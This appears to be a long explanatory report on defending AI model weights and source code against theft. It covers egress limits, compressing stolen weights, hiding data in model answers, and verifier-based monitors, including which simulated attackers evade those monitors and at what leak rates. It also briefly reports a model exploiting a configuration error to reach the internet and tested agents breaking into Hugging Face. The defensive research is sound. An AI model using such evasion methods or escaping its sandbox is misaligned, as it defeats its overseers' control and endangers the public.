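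If a company answered 100 million questions a day in this way, it would need to send only 125 megabytes a day. At that rate, it would take about 22 years to send out a one-terabyte model, but only 40 days to send out five gigabytes of code. Customers would notice the loss of quality, so a company might reserve such a severe limit for a model it considered exceptionally dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that the same methods could help someone who can query a model extract more proprietary information with each bit.

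### Smaller copies of the weights

Thieves can also compress the data they steal. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could shrink a copy of a model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little lasting damage. A company that compresses a model needs it to keep running efficiently, but a thief can accept a copy that doesn't work at first and repair it later with far less computing power than training a new model would take.

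The researchers estimated the effect on the theft of 3.6 terabytes of weights from a model like GPT-4. They assumed the thief controls 200,000 user accounts and can hide stolen data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. Under these assumptions, their formula gives the following times.

| What each account receives in a day | Time to take the full weights | Time if the thief compresses them 32-fold |
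|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues also assumed that the company has a 0.1 per cent chance of discovering the theft on any given day. A thief limited to text would then have a 0.2 per cent chance of finishing undetected without compression and an 83 per cent chance with it. The real difference may be smaller or larger, because the calculation doesn't account for a thief becoming easier to notice when sending more data.

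The evidence for such strong compression comes mainly from small models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights) scored 56.5 per cent on a test of general knowledge before compression and 54.9 per cent after 16-fold compression and repair. At about 28-fold compression, its score fell to 48.4 per cent. The score of a model with seven billion parameters fell from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent at only sevenfold compression, although the researchers did much less to repair it.

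The claim about 100-fold compression relies on a larger model whose compressed weights closely matched the originals, but the researchers didn't fully test how well the compressed model worked. Companies also often run their models in a form already two to four times smaller than the original, and a thief who starts from such a copy could shrink it by less than these ratios suggest. Still, a company that bases its limit on outgoing data on the full size of its weights is probably overestimating how long a theft would take.

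Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights themselves:

- They trained a model to resist compression, which made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress.
- They considered regularly rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that fragments stolen on different days would not fit together. An attacker could cheaply undo this for a single layer of a model, but rebuilding a whole model seemed much harder.
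- They hid a mark in the weights that records when and where the company made that copy. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training. They did not test whether a thief who knew about the mark could remove it.

The mark takes few resources and seems the most promising of the three, but it only helps a company trace a theft after it has succeeded.

As the table shows, video needs so much capacity that a limit high enough to allow it gives the weights almost no protection. A simpler precaution, which Brown and colleagues recommend, is to physically separate the servers that hold the language model from those that produce images, speech or video. The language model's servers then need only enough capacity to send text to the others.

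### Hidden data in ordinary answers

An inference server runs the model and sends answers to users, so a company can't disconnect it as it could a server that only stores weights. An intruder who controls an inference server can use steganography, hiding stolen data inside answers that look ordinary, while an accomplice poses as a customer and collects them.

This is possible because a language model writes by choosing among several plausible tokens. If "big" and "large" would both fit a sentence, the intruder could use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The answer would still read well, and the customer could recover the data without access to the company's network.

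Simple filters catch only clumsy attempts to hide data in text. One filter can look for long strings of numbers, and another can use a second language model to flag improbable text. Neither works well against an intruder who uses only words that the model might have chosen anyway. A company can also block any message that doesn't answer a logged request. This stops the server from contacting the accomplice unprompted, but the accomplice can get around the rule by sending the server questions to answer.

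### Replaying answers on a trusted machine

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed checking a model's answers by repeating its choices on a separate, trusted machine called the verifier. The choices look random, but a computer derives them from a starting number called a seed. If the company commits to a seed before the model answers, the same model, question and seed should produce the same text.

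Suppose the next word can be "on" (50 per cent probability), "beside" (30 per cent) or "under" (20 per cent). One common method turns the seed into a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 gives "on", one between 0.5 and 0.8 gives "beside", and a higher one gives "under". If the number is 0.62, the server should write "beside". If it writes "on", its output doesn't match the seed, even though "on" was the most likely word.

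The verifier reads the question and the recorded answer together and works out the correct choice at every position in a single pass, which is usually several times faster than generating the answer again. This also keeps one difference from affecting the rest of the comparison. If the verifier wrote its own answer and chose "beside" where the server had written "on", the two texts would soon have little in common.

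But an honest server's output doesn't always match the verifier's. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order may depend on how many other users the server is handling. If the seed gives 0.5001, a server that calculates the probability of "on" as 0.5000 will write "beside", while a verifier that calculates it as 0.5002 will get "on".

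To see how common these differences are, Rinberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's 4o-mini model the same question 1,000 times with the same seed, then counted the different continuations at each point in the answers. About 95 per cent of these points had only one continuation, and nearly all the rest had two. With a Llama model on a machine they controlled, 99.8 per cent had only one. An intruder who wants to escape notice therefore has to hide data in the few places where an uncompromised server's answers might also have differed.

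For each token, the verifier estimates how likely it is that an honest server with small rounding differences would have chosen it. The researchers then sorted the tokens into three groups:

| Group | Probability under the seed | Position in the model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Above the threshold | Any |
| Suspicious | Below the threshold | Near the top |
| Dangerous | Below the threshold | Further down |

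This also lets the company calculate how much data could be hidden. The intruder can hide nothing at a position where the verifier would accept only one token. A choice between two acceptable tokens can carry one bit, and a choice among eight can carry three, because the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options. Without any check, a token can carry about 16 bits. If 2 per cent of positions had two acceptable tokens and the rest had one, the average would be 0.02 bits per token, or about 0.1 per cent of the unchecked capacity.

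Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on two Llama models, with three and eight billion parameters, and two Qwen models, the larger with 30 billion. They used 500 questions from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the check reduced the usable capacity to less than 0.5 per cent. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

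That calculation assumes that the accomplice receives every answer the company sends. If the accomplice's accounts received only 0.2 per cent of the traffic, the same theft would take more than 270 years. The calculation also assumes that the thief can't compress the weights. Compressing them 16-fold would cut the 200 days to 12.5.

The limit of 0.5 per cent also applies only to a thief who wants to avoid detection. Someone who doesn't mind being caught can ignore the check, fill every answer with hidden data and finish in a day. To prevent this, the company would have to read the alert and stop the server within hours, or hold back each answer until the verifier has approved it, which would make customers wait.

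Checking a random sample of answers takes less work than checking them all. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. One altered answer may not be enough to tell an attack from rounding differences, but a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The intruder must not be able to predict which answers the company will check, or they could hide the data in the others.

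The guarantee also requires that the logs contain exactly what the server sent, that the verifier is free of intruders, and that the intruder can't choose the seed. The server must also have no other way to send information. For example, it could hide data in the length of the pauses between words, which the verifier would miss because it examines only the text. Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending answers at a steady pace to prevent this.

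The verifier also needs its own copy of the weights, so it becomes another machine to protect. Unlike the inference server, it only has to report whether an answer passed, so the company can give it a very low egress limit. It can also run simpler software, because it doesn't have to keep up with customer requests.

### Combining evidence from many answers

It is less clear when these small signs should trigger an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues put the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags at under 1 per cent in their abstract but at 0.01 per cent in their introduction. If the errors were independent, a 500-token answer would contain at least one false flag about 5 per cent of the time at a rate of 0.01 per cent, and about 99 per cent of the time at a rate of 1 per cent. A company that raised an alarm at every flag could face a manageable number of false alarms or an almost constant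 stream of them, depending on the rate.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a monitor that combines evidence from many answers. Mismatches with the verifier are too common to be useful on their own, since between 41 and 87 per cent of harmless answers, depending on the model, contained at least one. But most harmless mismatches occur where two tokens were almost tied, so a mismatch is more suspicious if the expected token was well ahead of the next-best token.

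The monitor therefore uses seven thresholds for the expected token's lead, starting at zero. For each threshold, it records whether an answer contains a mismatch where the lead was at least that large. The researchers chose the thresholds using 125 harmless answers, then used another 125 to set a cautious upper estimate of how often each kind of mismatch occurs without an attack.

For each size, the monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After every answer, it multiplies the score by

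1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and q is the upper estimate of the harmless rate. λ controls how strongly the score reacts, and the monitor sets it using only earlier answers.

Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If 10 per cent of answers contain a mismatch, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, as in a fair bet. If an attack raises the rate to 50 per cent, two answers typically include one mismatch and multiply the score by 5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75, so the score passes 200 after about 11 answers.

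The monitor raises an alarm when the average of its seven scores reaches 200. A gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair or unfavourable bets and never borrows has at most a 1-in-200 chance of ever reaching £200. The same mathematics gives the monitor at most a 0.5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm if its estimates of the harmless rates are high enough. There is up to a 0.5 per cent chance that they aren't, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. By comparison, a daily test with a 1 per cent error rate would have a 97 per cent chance of raising a false alarm within a year.

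Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor against two simulated attackers. The weaker one knows the probability the model assigns to each token but not the random numbers generated from the seed, so it often changes tokens where the expected one had a clear lead. The stronger one also knows the random numbers and changes a token only where another was nearly tied with it. They simulated 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each attack on each of four models.

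| Model | Weaker attacker: median answers before the alarm | Stronger attacker: fastest leak tested, in bits per token | Stronger attacker: streams caught at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught the weaker attacker in every stream and never raised a false alarm. It did much worse against the stronger attacker, especially at lower leak rates. On Qwen3-32B, for example, it caught every stream that leaked 0.026 bits per token but only 5.6 per cent of those that leaked 0.010.

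The stronger attacker escaped most easily on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. These models had about three to four times as many harmless mismatches as the other two, including more where the expected token had a clear lead. The extra mismatches made the attacker harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that this design causes the problem.

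Even the leaks that the monitor missed would carry model weights out slowly. Suppose a company sends out one terabyte of text a day, at four bytes per token. If each token leaked 0.030 bits, a thief who received all the text could collect slightly less than a gigabyte a day and would need almost three years to copy a one-terabyte model.

The monitor can catch a leak too late to protect a small secret. It caught the fastest leak from Qwen3-32B after a median of 30 answers, but a 256-bit encryption key would already have left after about 12. A thief who had earlier copied an encrypted backup of the weights or the source code might need only that key to read it. Such keys should therefore stay off servers that answer the public.

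The researchers also tried the three groups from the earlier study as a simple alarm triggered by the first dangerous token. It flagged 98 per cent of harmless streams on one model and all of them on the other three. Honest servers sometimes chose a low-ranked token because the seed required it, and a rounding difference at that point was enough to set off the alarm. The alarm also missed the weaker attacker every time, because that attacker used only tokens near the top of the model's ranking, which counted as suspicious but not dangerous.

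This result shows that a company can't ignore the suspicious tokens, but it doesn't refute the earlier study, which deliberately left open how a company should combine the scores. The weaker attacker leaked 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, or roughly 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the unchecked capacity. The limit of 0.5 per cent therefore seems to hold only if the company also reacts when suspicious tokens become unusually common.

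The new monitor's guarantee holds only if the company measures the harmless rates while it knows the server is clean. It may have to measure them again after changing the model, the hardware or the software. A change in what customers ask could also cause false alarms. In the tests, every answer in an attack stream came from the compromised server. An intruder who altered only one answer in a hundred would be much harder to detect, although the theft would take about a hundred times as long.

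### The same limit applied to source code

A limit of this kind does not protect source code well, because source code is too small. At 0.5 per cent of 1,000 gigabytes a day, a thief can take five gigabytes daily, about the size of the data advertised after the Mistral theft.

| Stolen data | Size | Time at 1,000 GB a day | Time at 5 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 TB | 1 day | 200 days |
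| The same weights, compressed 16-fold | 62.5 GB | 1.5 hours | 12.5 days |
| A company's codebase | 5 GB | 7 minutes | 1 day |
| One product's code | 20 MB | 2 seconds | 6 minutes |
| A description of one technique | 1 KB | Less than a millisecond | Less than a second |

This is only an illustration, because companies normally keep most of their code on other machines. An inference server needs the program that runs the model but not the code that trained it, so a company can protect its training code from an intruder on that server by never putting it there.

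A company would have to limit the machine that holds the code to sending 25 megabytes a day for a five-gigabyte theft to take 200 days. This limit might work for a build server that sends out little except finished programs over a closed network. It would be impractical for a programmer's laptop, which may send more than that in a single video call. Data-loss prevention software on staff devices checks the content of outgoing data rather than the amount, but encryption can defeat it.

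A company also cannot check what its programmers send by regenerating it, as a verifier can with a language model's answers. The seed, the question and the weights determine almost every word of a model's answer, but nothing comparable determines what a person will write in an email or upload to a website, so the company has no expected version to compare it with.

Thiergart and colleagues rely on isolation to protect code at the highest security level. In their design, the wider network where researchers work has no connection to any outside network, and staff can use it only from guarded buildings. A thief inside would have to carry the code out physically or find another way to get data to an outside network. Programmers would lose direct access to outside software packages and online tools, and they could no longer work from home.

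## What AI developers have in place and what is required of them

The leading AI developers have published detailed plans for protecting model weights but have said much less about source code. Most of this information comes from the companies themselves. They may not have carried out everything they planned, and outsiders have tested only some of the protections they have installed.

### Which thieves the companies aim to stop

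Anthropic has been the most specific about the attackers it expects. In May 2025, it described how it had implemented its ASL-3 security standard, a set of precautions for models that might help people make biological or other weapons. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and the number does not correspond to RAND's level 3.) The standard is meant to protect weights from attackers such as criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and "basic insiders". It does not cover nation-state attackers, sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

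Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) uses "basic" only for insiders who have neither lasting nor temporary access to the systems that process the weights. The standard therefore does not cover an employee who can request such access. Until 14 May 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's list of revisions (2026). The company called the change minor, but it excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights.

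The standard also leaves out source code, which Anthropic says it protects through other parts of its security programme. The company's October 2024 plans, which it described as non-binding, were broader. They included clearance levels for staff, restricted access to training techniques, monitoring of access to "high value IP" and regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices. Code that contains a valuable training technique would presumably have counted as high value IP.

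Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capabilities needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capabilities also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the April 2025 version for not discussing which attackers the company planned to withstand. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed model weights, training data and customer data among the company's critical assets. The list is not exhaustive, but it notably omits source code.

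Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used RAND's security levels in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended level 2 for models that could substantially help people make weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. Readers can easily compare these recommendations with RAND's list of attackers, but the levels are for model weights rather than source code, and a recommended level is not evidence that Google has reached it.

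Other developers have similar priorities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, lists the security of model weights as one of nine features that developers' policies tend to share, but has no equivalent entry for code.

### Measures the companies say they have installed

In July 2025, City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that OpenAI had begun to separate its most sensitive projects under a system called "information tenting". Only people formally admitted to a project could see its work, including its code, or discuss it. The company reportedly developed some projects, including its o1 model, on isolated, offline systems and used fingerprint scans. OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular breach.

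Sixteen months later, OpenAI's critics still described a shared repository holding most of the company's code, so the tents may have covered only a few projects.

Anthropic's 2025 report and OpenAI's 2026 publications describe many of the same kinds of controls:

| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | A physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, with a time limit | Multifactor authentication, approval by several people and detailed logs |
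| Outgoing data | An early version of a limit on data leaving the systems that hold weights | Running models have restricted outgoing connections by default |
| Insiders | Access based on role, and alerts for unusual activity | Screening and training of staff, and monitoring for unusual activity |
| Changes to code | Extra reviews, signed commits and named owners for the most important parts | AI tools that check changes for flaws |
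| Decoys | Fake targets that reveal intruders | None described |

Anthropic applied its extra controls on code changes to repositories containing weights or security infrastructure. These controls guard against malicious changes, not copying. The company's approval rule would be more useful against theft if it extended to the company's most valuable code. The rule does apply to employees the ASL-3 standard does not cover, so Anthropic's precautions against insiders are better than its stated aim suggests.

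OpenAI made larger changes after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced better encryption and protection for weights. The company also paused internal work on its Astra model wherever the work did not meet the new requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described changes to the company's research systems. OpenAI was removing shared services that might be vulnerable, reducing permanent access rights and collecting better security logs. It had also added barriers so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet. The changes were mainly meant to contain AI agents, but a human thief on a research server would face the same barriers. The barriers would help less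 against a thief who copied the code from a programmer's laptop.

OpenAI's response times would protect weights much better than code. In August, the company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. In that hour, an agent with a connection of 100 megabits a second could send 45 gigabytes. That is nine times the size of the data advertised after the Mistral theft, but only about 2 per cent of two terabytes of weights.

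By November, OpenAI had a system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A connection of 100 megabits per second can carry about 440 megabytes in that time, so the system would prevent the theft of a five-gigabyte codebase but not of a single product's code.

OpenAI also searched its existing systems for flaws. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August, according to one person in the Reuters story carried by NDTV. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a campaign by more than 250 people across over 100 service areas. They dealt with 53 urgent or high-priority problems on the first day. They also found that some approved repairs had not yet reached every running system.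 Hacktron had got into OpenAI through a similar gap, a forum that lacked a year-old fix.

AI tools now handle almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. The tools also look for accounts with more access than they need. If OpenAI removes that excess access, it could reduce how much code a thief can copy with one account.

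### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic and OpenAI both hold ISO 27001 certificates and have had SOC 2 Type II audits. Outside assessors check that a company manages security systematically and that its controls operate over a period of time, but the certificates and audits do not show that a skilled thief would fail to copy the source code.

Outside auditors also examined Anthropic's early design for ASL-3. Anthropic said the auditors made important suggestions but did not say what they were. The company planned to allow fewer exceptions to its controls, which was a sensible priority. CrowdSec, for example, lost about 170 repositories through an exception for one former employee.

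In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and began publishing Risk Reports, which estimate the dangers from its deployed models. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of these reports and must approve the reviewers. The reviews could improve scrutiny of Anthropic's security, but they may not examine who can copy its code because they focus on the danger from its models.

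ailabwatch wanted OpenAI to publish the results of attempted break-ins, including statements that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed. The blog noted that OpenAI had declined to share security incidents in the past. The company has released more information since then, but much of it is hard to interpret. In the 2026 campaign, for instance, OpenAI reproduced 19.5 per cent of the suspected flaws on a running system and had to reverse only 0.53 per cent of its repairs. It did not say how many flaws it had found, and neither figure measures how many it missed.

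OpenAI also disclosed in November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because one of them had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The barriers introduced in August therefore still had a gap a month later, but the monitoring detected the model using it.

The best public evidence of the companies' security from outsiders comes from people the companies had not hired. Hacktron reached OpenAI's shared repository, and Cathedral Systems said it had reached Anthropic's internal discussions. For Google, the closest equivalent is the trial of Linwei Ding, where prosecutors told a jury how he got documents past the company's controls. That evidence is from 2022 and 2023, so Google may have improved its security since.

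OpenAI has now brought in one of these outsiders. It announced on 3 November that Cathedral's researchers would test its defences alongside its own staff, according to a statement quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. It also raised its rewards for people who report flaws, to as much as $172,000 for exceptional findings, more than three times the minimum price that thieves asked for GitHub's stolen repositories. The rewards may attract outside hackers, but they offer little to an employee who can already open the code and does not need a flaw to steal it.

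### Legal and voluntary requirements

The companies wrote these policies themselves and can change them. Anthropic (2026) called its policy voluntary when it published the February revision. Some of these commitments are now required by law, but mainly those that cover model weights.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not set a minimum level of protection, require an outside security audit or extend this duty to source code. A developer has to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury.

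The gap exists because the law is about catastrophes. OpenAI's framework defines severe harms as those in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A code theft that cost the company $1 billion in lost business would not meet this definition, because no model would have caused the loss.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding about insiders. Signing it is voluntary, but the code gives companies a recognised way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories have to specify which attackers their security is designed to stop, and these must include insiders. The code also calls for encryption, access controls and background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased weights. OpenAI's framework groups its security measures under similar headings.

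The code of practice leaves companies considerable freedom to decide how capable an attacker they will try to stop. Its security measures are meant for the model and the equipment that holds it, so they protect source code mostly as a side effect. For example, a check on everyone who can access the weights would not cover a programmer who can read the training code but not the weights. The AI Act gives the code of practice some force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

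In the United States, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

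The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. How well the audits protect source code will depend largely on what those standards count as an internal control. An auditor who examined only how companies handle dangerous models might check everyone with access to the weights but not check who can copy the training code. The protection will also depend on whether auditors can test the controls themselves and publish their findings.

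On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If the state wins, developers may be liable for weak security that endangers the public even where no AI law sets a standard. The case would be a poor model for lawsuits over stolen code, however, because the main victim of that theft is usually the company itself.

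Trade secret law probably gives companies the most direct legal reason to protect their code, because it only protects information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. That standard is much lower than what it would take to stop a capable intelligence service.

### The cost to research

The specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues disagreed over strict compartments, but both sides generally accepted that strong security was necessary and would be expensive.

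Few experts disputed the first two levels, which consist mostly of ordinary good practice and place little burden on staff. Nearly all also considered insiders and spies a primary danger. They disagreed more about physical protection. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential for defending against states. Each group may have been judging by the attacks it knew best.

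OpenAI's experience supports the objection that strict compartments slow research. According to City AM, the company's compartments, called tents, frustrated some teams and hampered collaboration. Reuters reports that AI research grew out of universities, where scientists discussed their work freely, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture to attract staff and encourage breakthroughs. Extra security could also complicate both companies' plans to go public if it delayed their products.

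Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that some of its employees now worry more about this openness because the technology is becoming more powerful. OpenAI's behaviour since August is evidence against the strongest version of Will DePue's claim that AI companies can't give up speed for security. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored activity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the new safety requirements slow its releases.

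However, OpenAI accepted these delays after a public embarrassment, mainly to control its own models. DePue may still be right about theft, which is less visible and does harm that is harder to measure. A company can see that a project is two weeks late but may never find out that a competitor caught up by using its code.

Reasonable people can disagree about whether strict compartments are worthwhile, because the answer depends on how likely they think theft is without them. Suppose compartments slow a company's research by 10 per cent, so that it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose also that a successful theft would cut its lead over a rival by six months, and that compartments reduce the chance of such a theft from 30 to 10 per cent a year. The expected saving is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months a year, equal to the loss. If compartments still reduced the chance of theft to 10 per cent, the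 saving would be twice the loss if the chance without them were 50 per cent, and a quarter of the loss if it were 15 per cent.

Nobody knows these probabilities well, and the public record of thefts is too incomplete to supply them. The slowdown is also uncertain, but a company could measure it by trying compartments on a few projects first.

The calculation also covers only the company's own interests. If a stolen technique helped someone build a dangerous system, the public would bear much of the harm, so a company weighing only its lead would spend too little on security. On the other hand, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some techniques benefit many people when they spread, and that experts disagree about whether to share or restrict general improvements in AI. A company that keeps a cheap training method secret protects its profits, but it may also prevent hospitals and universities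 from using that method.

### Know-how that leaves in conversation

A more basic objection to protecting source code is that the most valuable ideas may leak without any code being copied. Participants in the RAND workshop noted that the attention mechanism, the central idea in the transformer design behind most language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They consistently ranked human sources as the most important threat. These include employees who unintentionally reveal too much at a conference, which restricting access to a repository can't prevent.

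Staff who change jobs also take their knowledge with them, including which experiments worked, even if the company requires them to return their laptops and sign confidentiality agreements. On this view, strict controls on code slow down honest programmers without keeping the ideas inside the company.

An idea is often only a small part of what a thief needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a complete training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code. At forty characters a line, 30,000 lines contain 1.2 million characters, which would take about 22 hours to dictate at 900 characters a minute. Nobody could remember them all. Someone could describe a single technique in a minute or two, but the listener would still have to write the code, choose the settings and find the mistakes that the original team had already corrected.

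Compartments also reduce leaks through conversation, because people cannot reveal what they don't know. A programmer who has worked on only one part of a training system can describe that part but not the rest. This is a good reason for compartments to limit who knows a technique as well as who can open its files.

The value of protecting the code itself depends on how long a rival would need to rebuild it. If a technique stays valuable for six months and a rival who has only heard about it needs two months to make it work, protecting the code denies the rival a third of the benefit. AI coding agents are shortening that delay. If they reduced it to a week, the rival would lose only about 4 per cent of the benefit, and the company would gain more from limiting who learns about the technique than from adding another control to the repository.
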